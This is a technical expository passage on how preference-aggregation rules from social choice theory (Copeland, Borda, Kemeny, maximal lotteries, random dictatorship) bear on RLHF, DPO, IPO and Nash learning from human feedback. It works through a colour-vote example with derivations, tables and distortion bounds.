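Red overtook blue in the colour vote because its unanimous win over green counted for more than blue's two narrow wins. A developer can remove this advantage by recording only which colour won each pair, not by how much. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues prove that the fitted reward then puts a Condorcet winner first. This is the most favourable general result for RLHF, because it doesn't require people's preferences to fit the Bradley–Terry model or any other pattern.

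### Counting wins instead of votes

The change to the training loss is small. Instead of one term for every recorded comparison, the loss has one term for every pair of responses, and that term counts only the majority's choice:

−Σ 1[P(y ≻ z) > 1/2] · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs, and the indicator 1[·] is 1 if a majority prefers y to z and 0 otherwise. For the colours, the loss has three terms: blue over red, blue over green and red over green.

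Xiao and colleagues call this method Copeland RLHF, after a voting rule that ranks candidates by Copeland score. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of other candidates it beats by majority. Blue's score is 2, red's is 1 and green's is 0. If no pair is tied, the fitted rewards are in the same order as the Copeland scores.

The proof reuses the argument for Borda scores. At the minimum of the ordinary loss, the predicted shares for each response add up to its actual shares. Majority labels turn every actual share into 1 or 0, so the condition becomes

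Σ_{z≠y} σ(r(y) − r(z)) = the number of responses that y beats.

A larger total still requires a larger reward, so the rewards rank the responses by their wins. A Condorcet winner among m responses has m − 1 wins, and every other response has at most m − 2 because it loses to the Condorcet winner.

The rule also respects unanimity when every person ranks all the responses, for the same reason as the Borda count does.

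A second theorem applies to ordinary RLHF, with its loss unchanged. It assumes that exactly one person compares each pair of responses, though different people may judge different pairs and the labels may form a cycle. Each recorded share is then already 1 or 0, so the ordinary and modified losses are the same. If one response wins all its comparisons, it gets the highest reward.

With only a majority label for each pair, the rewards can violate unanimity. If the labels for a prompt favour A over B, B over C and C over A, all three responses get the same reward, even though every recorded comparison of A and B favours A.

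### Why the winner's reward has no limit

The equation in Xiao and colleagues' proof has no solution when there is a Condorcet winner. The winner's m − 1 predicted shares would have to add up to m − 1, but each is below 1 at any finite reward. So the proof does not, strictly, cover votes with a Condorcet winner, which matter most here.

Their conclusion still holds. The small penalty on squared rewards that Siththaranjan and colleagues use guarantees a finite minimum here too, and the rewards keep the same order. Without a penalty, the winner's lead over every rival grows without bound as the loss approaches its lowest possible value, because raising the winner's reward reduces the loss on its own comparisons and doesn't affect the others.

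For any fixed β, as the winner's lead over a rival grows without bound, so do its odds against that rival in the Gibbs formula. The winner's probability therefore tends to 1, provided that the reference policy gives it some probability. With finite rewards, exact Condorcet consistency was impossible whenever the reference policy could produce two or more responses. With majority labels, the policy achieves it in the limit of a perfect fit, without the developer having to lower β.

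The sampling of pairs also stops mattering in this limit. With the vote shares, blue had the highest reward only if green made up less than 20% of the sampled responses. Blue wins both its comparisons under majority labels, so the loss on them can fall to zero however rarely they appear. A modest penalty on the rewards changes this very little. If the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards and each of blue's two comparisons counts once in the loss, the comparison of red with green would have to count about three million times before red's reward caught up with blue's.

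Because the policy depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β, this unbounded growth of the rewards has the same effect as removing the KL penalty. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If everyone prefers one of two responses, the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite reward gap to match the data, and the optimal policy never gives the other response, whatever the value of β.

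A few labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer a response and only three of them compare it with its rival, all three will prefer it about half the time. DPO's best fit to those three labels gives the rival a probability of zero. With a single label per pair, the best fit always gives the losing response a probability of zero.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three responses and one label for each pair. The first response beat both others and the second beat the third, matching the majority labels for blue, red and green. They trained a policy with one adjustable parameter per response for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. DPO moved all the probability to the first response at every penalty strength they tried. This outcome suits anyone who wants the majority's choice, but Azar and colleagues treat it as overfitting,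 because three labels were enough to remove the reference model's influence on the policy.

They also point out that the opposite case is probably more common. When there are many possible responses and the dataset is small, most responses appear only once or twice, and some never win. DPO pushes the probability of the responses that never win towards zero after a single defeat.

In another experiment by Azar and colleagues, DPO missed a Condorcet winner that beats each of three other responses by 75 to 25. At β = 0.1, DPO favoured a response that beats one rival by 99 to 1 but loses to the other two. With even sampling, DPO's exact optimum would put the Condorcet winner first, because its average share against its rivals is 75%, compared with about 50% for the response that DPO chose. The miss must therefore come from the sample of labels or from unfinished training. Azar and colleagues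 instead blame the lopsided 99-to-1 comparison.

Discarding the size of each majority also loses information that some developers want. A response preferred by 51% of people gets the same label as one preferred by 99%, so a perfectly fitted policy always gives the preferred response in both cases. When a group is split 60–40 between two answers, preference matching would give them in that proportion, but this policy gives only the majority's answer.

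The weakened penalty also does less to keep out text that nobody compared, which the labels do not rank at all.

### What a finite reward does

In practice, reward models assign finite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that this makes ordinary RLHF more robust than DPO, because a regularised reward model underfits the labels, which leaves the KL penalty some effect. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, although stopping training early can help.

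The colours show how much difference a finite reward makes. Take the three majority labels and add the penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards. By symmetry, red's reward is 0 and the other two are a for blue and −a for green. Setting the derivative with respect to blue's reward to zero gives

σ(−a) + σ(−2a) = 0.1a.

The solution is a ≈ 1.76. With an even reference policy and β = 1, blue gets 83% of the answers, red 14% and green 2.5%. When the reward model learned from the vote shares instead, blue got only 38% and red 51% at the same β.

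The next table gives blue's probability under weaker penalties on the rewards, again with an even reference policy.

| Penalty on squared rewards | Blue's reward | β = 10 | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.76 | 39% | 63% | 83% | 97% |
| 0.005 | 3.39 | 45% | 82% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.0005 | 5.25 | 52% | 93% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| none | no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

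Cutting the penalty tenfold adds less than 2 to blue's reward, because the remaining loss shrinks exponentially as the gap widens. The rewards therefore grow slowly, though without limit, as the penalty shrinks, and a large β still keeps the policy from choosing blue almost every time even when the penalty is tiny. At β = 0.1, a value researchers often use, blue gets over 99.9% in every row, compared with 4.5% when the reward model learned from the vote shares.

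IPO, which Azar and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also avoids infinite rewards, because its reward cannot exceed 1. With majority labels and even sampling, the rewards are 5/6 for blue, 1/2 for red and 1/6 for green. Blue then gets 45% of the answers at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. A developer who combined majority labels with IPO would get limiting consistency and modal consistency from an even reference policy, and β would still control how far the policy moves. The developer would not get exact consistency, which bounded rewards rule out.

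### The winner of the labels and the winner of the vote

Xiao and colleagues use the single-label theorem to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing many of social choice theory's tests. They argue that the theorem's assumption is realistic because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. But the theorem is about the winner of the recorded labels, which may differ from the winner in the whole population because one label per comparison is a very small sample of what people think.

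Suppose a developer collects one label for each pair of colours, each from a different person chosen at random. Blue beats red 60% of the time and green 60% of the time, so it wins both comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Red always beats green, so it wins both its comparisons whenever it beats blue, which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, so no colour wins both its comparisons.

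A policy that fits single labels perfectly would therefore choose red slightly more often than blue. If the reference distribution is even and the policy stays at it when the labels form a cycle, the policy chooses red 48% of the time, blue 44% and green 8%, averaged over many such datasets, at any β. The theorem holds in each dataset, but blue, the Condorcet winner of the vote, comes second on average.

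More labels per pair help, but slowly. The table assumes that the developer draws a separate group of people for each pair from a large population with the same preferences, and records the majority's choice.

| Labels per pair | Blue wins both | Red wins both | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 11 | 57% | 25% | 19% |
| 25 | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

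How the developer assigns people to pairs also matters. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of a procedure in which each person ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. If one randomly chosen person ranks all three colours, blue wins both comparisons 60% of the time, because the three people who prefer blue to red also prefer it to green. No cycle can occur, but each "majority" label then records only one person's preference, and the result is the same as choosing a voter at random and adopting their favourite.

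When different people label each pair, a Condorcet winner is less likely to win all its labels as the list of responses grows. If 90% of people prefer it to each rival, it wins them all 73% of the time among four responses and 43% of the time among nine. If only 60% prefer it to each rival, these figures fall to 22% and under 2%. It may still have the most wins after losing a comparison or two, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

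The calculation so far assumes the reward model fits each prompt's labels separately. Real reward models share parameters across prompts, which undoes the effect of single labels. If a thousand differently worded requests for a colour each have one label per pair, a model that gives "blue" about the same reward for all of them cannot reproduce every label. Its best fit matches the average of the labels, which recovers the original vote shares, so the rewards follow the Borda scores again and red comes first.

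Dong and colleagues prove a version of this for different responses to a single prompt. If a reward model's internal representation doesn't distinguish two responses, the model can learn only the average result of their comparisons. For example, a dataset might contain many wordings of each colour and one label for every pair of wordings. A model that represents all the wordings of a colour the same way is effectively trained on many votes for each pair of colours, so the assumption of one label per pair no longer describes what it learns.

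So single labels don't explain much of RLHF's success. A reward model that memorised them would reproduce their sampling noise, and one that generalised well would again favour the Borda winner. A simpler explanation is that the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are often the same response, as they are whenever preferences are strongly transitive. Xiao and colleagues describe the consistency of current practice as largely incidental, a by-product of the cost of collecting labels. They recommend Copeland RLHF to developers who can afford several labels per comparison.

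Taking a majority vote on each pair before training differs from collecting one label per pair, because it combines the labels before the size of the majority can influence the reward model. If enough people judge each pair, every wording and every prompt gets the label "blue over red", so sharing parameters across them does no harm.

### Who uses majority labels

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each comparison and treat the disagreement as noise. Their examples include work on summarising text with human feedback, constitutional AI (in which written principles guide a model's training) and red teaming (in which people try to provoke harmful answers). They don't estimate how many people typically vote on each comparison, which determines how often the label matches the population's majority view.

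The evidence from Xiao and colleagues is also indirect. They cite the papers behind two public datasets, HelpSteer and OpenAssistant, as examples of studies that assume leading models learn from aggregated labels. Their own analysis instead assumes one label per comparison, and they say the main limitation of Copeland RLHF is that it needs many more labellers and much more data. They report no experiments that train a language model with the modified loss.

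A real reward model may also be unable to represent the Copeland order. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the theorem assumes each response's reward can be set independently. Ge and colleagues had already proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, no rule based only on majority winners can always respect unanimity.

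The problem can arise with a single feature. Suppose its value is 0 for green, 1 for blue and 2 for red. Any reward proportional to this feature puts red or green first, never blue, whatever the labels are. Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each response's reward. With a weight of 1 on the feature, a correction of just over 1 for blue produces the majority order of blue, red, green.

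Their method uses linear programming to choose the weights and corrections, minimising the total correction needed for the majority's choice in each comparison to lead by at least a fixed margin. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough comparisons to break it, but never a unanimous one. A Condorcet winner loses to no alternative, so it cannot be in a cycle. The method therefore keeps all its comparisons and gives it the highest reward. The margin can be finite, so the KL penalty can still affect the policy.

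But the corrections apply only to responses in the dataset. A new response is scored by the weighted sum alone, which still puts red above blue in the one-feature example. A second version of the method adjusts the weights to reduce such errors. On a dataset that records each person's labels, this version produced about 16% fewer violations of unanimity and majority preference than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

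### A loss that needs no majority vote

Taking a majority vote requires several labels for the same pair, which developers rarely have. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose a loss that works on individual labels and is meant to approximate Copeland's rule. They call it Soft Copeland. For one comparison with reward gap Δ, it is

−y · tanh(k · (σ(Δ/s) − 1/2)) + (λ/2)·Δ²,

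where y is +1 if the person preferred the first response and −1 otherwise. (The paper writes β and τ for k and s, but neither is the KL coefficient.) The first term rewards the model for getting the order right and levels off as the gap grows, so a large gap gains little over a moderate one. The second term keeps the rewards finite.

For a single pair with many labels, An and colleagues prove that the best gap always has the same sign as the majority's preference. This is also true of the Bradley–Terry loss, so the result doesn't distinguish the two methods. They also prove that, as the curve becomes a sharp step, a score based on it becomes a count of wins minus losses. The fitted rewards, rather than the voters, determine those wins and losses, so the theorem doesn't show that minimising the loss ranks responses by their Copeland scores.

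When the step is sharp and λ is close to zero, each comparison adds a fixed loss if the rewards contradict it and subtracts the same amount if they agree. Minimizing the total loss therefore selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual labels. Choosing this ranking is Kemeny's rule, another classical voting method, for which the same paper proposes a separate loss.

Kemeny's rule also puts a Condorcet winner first. If the winner were ranked lower, moving it to the top would change only its order relative to the options above it, and a majority prefers the winner to each of those, so the number of contradictions would fall. This is true however often each pair appears, as long as the winner is compared with every rival. For the five voters, the order blue, red, green contradicts four of the fifteen individual preferences, while red, blue, green contradicts five.

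However, the same loss can rank either red or blue first, depending on how strongly the developer penalises large reward gaps. If λ is large, the gaps stay small, and for small gaps the first term is nearly a straight line. The best rewards are then proportional to each response's total majority margin, which gives the Borda order, with red first. The loss is also not convex, so training could settle on a ranking that isn't the best one.

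An and colleagues tested the loss on synthetic votes over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate reward for each. Soft Copeland usually chose the Copeland winner when the majorities were clear, but it was sensitive to the settings when votes were nearly tied. In a test with several hidden groups of voters, the Bradley–Terry fit often missed the Condorcet winner, while the loss designed for Kemeny's rule always found it. An and colleagues did not train a language model with either loss.

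## Maximal lotteries and other randomised voting rules on the same votes

All the methods so far give each response a reward and then turn the rewards into probabilities. Social choice theorists also study rules that compute the probabilities directly from the votes. One of them, the maximal lottery, gives probability 1 to a Condorcet winner, however narrow its majorities. Germain Kreweras introduced it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

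### A game between two lotteries

Imagine two players who each choose a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the three colours. Each player draws a colour from their own lottery, and the five voters choose between the two colours. A player's payoff is the majority margin of their colour over the other one, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Write M(y, z) for the margin of y over z. A lottery p is maximal if its expected margin is never negative, whatever lottery q the opponent chooses:

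Σ_y Σ_z p(y)·q(z)·M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every q.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) states the same condition in terms of vote shares: a random person prefers the draw from p to the draw from q at least half the time, with identical draws counting as half. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage at equilibrium, and the maximal lotteries are exactly the equilibrium strategies. Computer scientists call a maximal lottery a von Neumann winner.

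If there is a Condorcet winner c, the only maximal lottery picks c with probability 1. This lottery is maximal because c ties with itself and has a positive margin against every other response. Any other lottery p sometimes picks a different response. Its margin against c is zero when it picks c and negative otherwise, so its expected margin against c is negative and p is not maximal.

In the colour vote, the maximal lottery therefore always selects blue. Red's unanimous win over green has no effect, because a sensible opponent never plays green. The Borda count does include that win, because it averages a colour's results against all the other colours, even weak ones.

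Extra phrasings of a colour don't matter either. Suppose there are many texts for each colour, and each blue text beats every red and green text by 60 to 40. Then the blue texts together get probability 1, even if they are evenly matched with each other, so that no single text is a Condorcet winner. The proof is the same, except that the opponent plays a maximal lottery over the blue texts instead of always picking c. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use this idea to answer the objection that no single text is likely to beat every other possible text. In their example, a request to summarise the French Revolution, there may be no best summary, but there may be a group of good ones that each beat every summary outside the group.

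Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only randomised voting rule satisfying two consistency conditions, as Vojnović notes. The first is that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too. The second is that replacing an option with several variants should only divide up that option's probability, and the split should depend only on how people compare the variants. The Borda count satisfies the first condition but fails the second, as the extra phrasings of green showed, and no deterministic rule satisfies both.

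### Training a language model to play the game

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. Instead of a reward model, which scores one response at a time, it uses a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Without a KL penalty, the aim is to find the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

max over π, min over π′ of Σ_y Σ_z π(y)·π′(z)·P(y ≻ z).

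Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery. For n voters with no ties, P(y ≻ z) = 1/2 + M(y, z)/(2n), so replacing margins with shares only rescales the payoffs and adds a constant. The result still holds when some voters are indifferent, as long as they pick each response with equal probability.

They tested this on the colour vote with Gemma 2 2B, the model that learned to answer red under ordinary RLHF. They trained another copy with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which belongs to the same family as Nash learning. In SPO, the model produces a batch of answers, and each answer's reward is the average share of people who prefer it to the others in the batch. They took these shares directly from the same 2,048 recorded comparisons. This copy answered blue with probability close to 1, whether or not green was an option.

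With about 680 comparisons per pair, blue's 60–40 leads are more than five times their standard error, so blue was almost certainly the Condorcet winner in the sample too. Besides having different objectives, SPO trained for 30 epochs and PPO for 4, and a tenth of each SPO batch was a uniform sample of the three colours, so that no colour disappeared from the comparisons. The results still match the theory for both methods. Both runs had a KL coefficient of 0, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a penalty that keeps the model near its reference policy.

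### Four rules on the colour vote

The table compares the maximal lottery with three other randomised rules. The last column gives red's probability when the same people choose only between red and blue.

| Rule | red | blue | green | red, without green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Proportional to Borda count | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
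| Gibbs policy, β = 1, even reference | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

A maximal lottery suits decisions where the majority should prevail. A random person prefers a blue answer to a draw from random dictatorship 54% of the time, and to a draw from either of the other two rules 56% of the time, counting identical draws as half.

Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and adopts that person's first choice. Answers win in proportion to their first-place votes, so if 40% of voters put red first, red wins 40% of the time. Voters have no reason to lie, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter gets their stated first choice. But the rule ignores everything below first place, so it would never choose a compromise that everybody ranks second. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model before preference training already resembles a random dictatorship over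 the people who wrote its training text, with prolific writers counting for more.

Choosing each option with probability proportional to its Borda count is the same as drawing two options and one voter at random and returning the option that voter prefers. This rule is for cases where people can compare two options but can't rank a whole list. Voters again do best by answering honestly, because each decides only between the two options drawn. The drawback is that an option can't win unless it is drawn. Among ten responses, even a unanimous favourite wins only 20% of the time, because it appears in a fifth of the possible pairs.

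The Gibbs policy is meant to improve an existing model while preserving what it already does well. It is the only one of the four rules that uses a reference policy, so it can avoid nonsensical responses that nobody compared. When β = 1, the reference policy is uniform and the Bradley–Terry model holds, as it always does for two responses, the probabilities of any two responses are in the same ratio as their votes against each other.

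### What exact consistency costs

Suppose there are only two responses, and support for the first rises from 49.9% to 50.1%. Exact Condorcet consistency requires the probability of the first response to jump from 0 to 1, so no rule that is continuous in P can be exactly consistent. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses the same example to criticise both RLHF and Nash learning in their unregularized forms, because a tiny change in opinion switches the model from always giving one response to always giving the other.

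The jump makes the outcome very sensitive to who takes part. If 51% of a large population prefer the first response and a developer samples 1,000 people from it, a majority of the sample prefers the second response about a quarter of the time. An exactly consistent rule then gives every user the response that most of the population likes less. The Gibbs policy is continuous at any β above 0. With an even reference policy, the probability of a response changes by about 1/β percentage points for each point of support near an even split. A response with 51% support gets a probability of 51% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01, so the policy is still very steep at the small values of β common in research papers.

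Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, call a rule regular if adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. They study elections in which candidates arrive one at a time and the organisers can keep the current choice or switch to the newcomer, but cannot return to a rejected candidate. A regular rule can work under these conditions because existing candidates can only lose probability to the newcomer. They show that random dictatorship is regular, since a new option can only take voters' first choices away from the others.

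Maximal lotteries are not regular, meaning that adding a response can raise the probability of an existing one. Suppose two thirds of people prefer x to y, so x has probability 1. If we add a third response z that beats x and loses to y, each by two to one, the maximal lottery gives all three a third, and y rises from 0 to one third. This requires a majority cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner after the addition, it is either the new response or the one that was already winning, so no existing response gains probability.

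Proportional Borda and the Gibbs policy can fail even when there is a Condorcet winner. In the last table, adding green raises red's probability from 40% to 47% under proportional Borda and to 51% under the Gibbs policy.

This may seem surprising, because independence of irrelevant alternatives is also the main argument for the Gibbs formula. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, starts from known values for the options and asks how an agent should turn them into probabilities. The first condition is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference between their values. Let ψ(d) be this ratio when the difference is d. With three options, the ratio of the first to the third is the product of the ratio of the first to the second and the ratio of the second to the third, so

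ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂).

The second condition, monotonicity, requires a more valuable option to be more probable. The only increasing functions that satisfy the equation are exponentials, so the probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y)/β). (Pitis writes β for what is 1/β here.) The argument requires at least three options, because with two, many other increasing functions would satisfy the conditions.

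Pitis also derives the entropy term that makes this policy optimal. The derivation adds the condition that an option's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if the option disappeared. Together with the other conditions, this makes the value of a set of options equal to the average reward plus β times the entropy of the policy. The entropy term measures what the agent gains from being able to choose. Pitis calls the added condition a strong assumption, and the theorem assumes that having a choice is valuable.

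In RLHF, however, the values come from the comparisons, and adding green changes the reward gap between red and blue. So the step from rewards to probabilities satisfies Pitis's independence condition, but the whole rule from votes to probabilities doesn't. An uneven reference policy also violates monotonicity, since it can make a response with a lower reward more probable than one with a higher reward.

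Even with known values, the independence condition is wrong for near-duplicates. Pitis gives an example with eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase each other. The formula gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the other response 9%. One remedy is to choose a group of similar responses first, then a response within it.

### Adding the KL penalty to the game

Developers can give both players a KL penalty of strength τ, which produces the game whose equilibrium online IPO aims for. The first player's payoff becomes

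P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ·KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a draw from π to a draw from π′. Vojnović gives the equilibrium as the policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

This is the Gibbs formula with the reward replaced by the probability that people prefer y to the model's own answers. That probability is between 0 and 1, so each response has probability at least π_ref(y)·exp(−1/τ). If the reference policy can produce two or more responses, no response gets probability 1, so Nash learning, like RLHF, is not exactly consistent.

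With two responses, the formula simplifies. People's preference for y over a draw from π exceeds their preference for z over the same draw by exactly P(y ≻ z) − 0.5, whatever π is. The game therefore multiplies the reference odds of y against z by

exp((P(y ≻ z) − 0.5)/τ).

For a 60–40 vote with an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, the game multiplies the odds by e, so the more popular response gets 73% of the probability. The game has about the same effect as a Gibbs policy with β = 4τ when votes are narrow, but a weaker effect when they are lopsided. A unanimous vote multiplies the odds by at most exp(0.5/τ) in the game, whereas the reward gap fitted to a unanimous two-response vote is infinite.

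The next table gives the equilibrium for the three colours with an even reference policy.

| τ | red | blue | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 83% | 3% |
| 0.025 | 2% | 97% | 1% |

Modal consistency fails above τ ≈ 0.43 because green is then common enough for red to benefit from beating it. Online IPO has the same threshold. At τ = 0.025, blue gets 97%, whereas the Gibbs policy gives it only 4.5% at the comparable setting of β = 0.1.

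Limiting consistency holds for every vote with a Condorcet winner c, as long as the reference policy sometimes produces c. Let m be the smallest amount by which c's support exceeds one half, which is 0.1 for blue. By symmetry, the equilibrium policy π gets a payoff of at least one half against any opponent, including one that always answers c. Against that opponent, π's chance of winning is at most 0.5 − m·(1 − π(c)), and the opponent's KL penalty adds τ·ln(1/π_ref(c)) to π's payoff. The payoff can reach one half only if

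1 − π(c) ≤ τ·ln(1/π_ref(c))/m.

The right-hand side goes to zero as τ does. The bound guarantees blue at least 98.9% at τ = 0.001, though the true figure is much closer to 100%. No similar bound exists for ordinary RLHF, which can give the highest reward to another response.

The penalty also removes the jump. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that, for a broad class of penalties, the equilibrium is unique and changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the margins. By a similar argument, the absolute changes in the probabilities under the KL penalty sum to at most the largest change in any vote share, divided by τ. One voter in a thousand can change a share by at most 0.001, so at τ = 0.1 that voter can change the probabilities by at most 0.01 in total and has little to gain from lying.

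In *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, Korkmaz (2026) argues on axiomatic grounds that developers should prefer Nash learning to RLHF. Korkmaz proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, but that the Borda rule still fails key axioms when regularized.

The improvements can't include exact Condorcet consistency, because the KL penalty gives every response in the reference policy's support some probability. The penalty also rules out a strict form of Pareto optimality, under which a model never gives a response if everyone prefers another. At τ = 0.1, the model answers green 5% of the time, although everyone prefers red.

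With the penalty, the game also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives in the sense used so far for red and blue. At τ = 0.5, blue leads red by 55% to 45% when they are the only options, but red leads narrowly once green is available. The game does satisfy another version, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues take from Brandl and Brandt. In that version, the winner between two given lotteries depends only on how people compare the options those lotteries can produce. Adding green doesn't change the result between two lotteries over red and blue, but it does change which lottery is the equilibrium.

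### Between proportional shares and the majority's choice

A developer might want to represent minorities without going as far as random dictatorship. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, by Kim, Zhang and colleagues, calls a rule proportional if each option's probability is at least α times the share of people who put it first, for some fraction α above zero. No rule can be both proportional in this sense and exactly Condorcet consistent, because in a 51–49 vote a proportional rule must give the second option some probability and an exactly consistent rule must give it zero.

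Random dictatorship is perfectly proportional, with α = 1, but developers can't calculate it from comparisons because it depends on voters' first choices, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose half of a group rank three options a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every comparison is an even split, and random dictatorship chooses a or c with equal probability. If half ranked them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, every comparison would still be an even split, but random dictatorship would choose b or c with equal probability.

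But comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of people who put an option first. Anyone who puts y first prefers it to every rival, so the share who put y first can't exceed u(y), y's support in its worst comparison. Kim and colleagues make each option's probability proportional to u(y). For the colours, u is 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green, so the result is the same as random dictatorship. In the dinner vote, u is two thirds for curry and one third for each of the others. Curry gets 50%, and soup and pie get 25% each, although each dish was one person's first choice. For this vote, α is 0.75.

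To shift probability towards the Condorcet winner, they instead make the probabilities proportional to u(y)·exp(k·u(y)). (They write β for k, but a larger k favours the Condorcet winner more strongly, so it acts like the inverse of a KL coefficient.) Blue's probability rises from 60% at k = 0 to 92% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 20. A Condorcet winner has a u above one half and every rival has one below, so the Condorcet winner is the most probable option at every k, and its probability tends to 1 as k grows. The rule therefore satisfies modal and limiting consistency. It has no reference policy that could prevent this, but that also means nothing keeps the model near its starting point.

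Kim and colleagues tested the new rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They measured each rule's win rate, which is how often people preferred its choice to a film drawn at random. The win rate was 77.8% for RLHF and 77.1% for Nash learning, and α was 0 for both. As k increased, the new rule's win rate rose from 59.9% to 77.8%, while α fell from 0.49 to 0. The win rate is essentially the Borda score, so RLHF was bound to do well on it, and it doesn't measure how often a rule chose the Condorcet winner. When groups misreported their preferences, the probability of their favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the new rule at k = 1.

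They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on ten questions about favourite colours, using ten colours, 1,000 simulated people and 10,000 comparisons. The win rate against the original model rose from 62% at k = 0 to 84% at k = 1, and α fell from 0.088 to 0.0003. DPO reached 86%, with an α of zero to four decimal places. Such a large fall in α can't come from the formula alone, because moving from k = 0 to k = 1 changes any probability by a factor of at most e. Either k had a different scale in training, or the trained models were far from the target.

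On 52,000 general prompts, with GPT-4.1 in place of the people, k had much less effect. For groups with different preferences about style, the win rate rose from 84.0% to 85.3% and α fell from 0.50 to 0.36. For groups with different levels of expertise, both measures barely changed. GPT-4.1 also had to judge which group each answer suited, and the researchers think errors in these judgements hid some of the effect.

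### How much average satisfaction each method can lose

A method can respect majorities and still leave people less satisfied on average than they could be. Vojnović gives an example with three agents. One has a quarter of the total weight and prefers a response y₀ to y₁ by 6 units of reward. The other two share the remaining weight and prefer y₁ by 1 unit each. Averaging the rewards favours y₀, by 1.5 to 0.75. In the game, however, even a very strong preference counts only as a win probability of at most 1, and y₁ comes out ahead.

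*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get. In its model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y to z with probability σ(s·(u(y) − u(z))), where u now stands for that person's utility. A larger s means that people more reliably choose the response they value more. (The paper writes β for s and λ for the KL coefficient.) A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the method's average utility, in the worst case over all populations. A method with distortion 1 always achieves the best average utility, and a method with distortion 2 can lose half of it.

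Without a KL constraint, the distortion of maximal lotteries is

D(s) = (s/2)·(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5.0 at s = 10. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less when there are many responses. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority greatly values one response and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. They choose the sizes of the groups so that every comparison is an even split. The data then contain no clue about which response the minority values, although it has the highest average utility.

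RLHF without a KL constraint always gives the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this method is at most the square of D(s), or about 6.4 at s = 5. For large s, its distortion is at least about s, which is twice that of maximal lotteries. Both methods get worse as s grows, because people who choose almost without error reveal very little about how strongly they feel.

With a KL constraint, each method has to choose among policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, and the benchmark is the best policy in that set. The distortion of Nash learning stays at D(s), for every reference policy, every limit on the divergence and every way of sampling the comparisons. The proof takes only a few lines. Write U(π) for the average utility of π, and let π* be the policy in the set with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy π does at least as well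 as any opponent in the set, so people prefer it to π* at least half the time. A straight-line bound on the logistic function gives

P(π ≻ π*) − 0.5 ≤ s·U(π)/4 − (σ(s) − 0.5)·U(π*).

The left-hand side is at least zero, so U(π*)/U(π) can't exceed s/(4·(σ(s) − 0.5)), which equals D(s). The guarantee also holds in the KL-regularized game. There, the benchmark is the best policy that is no further from the reference than the equilibrium is.

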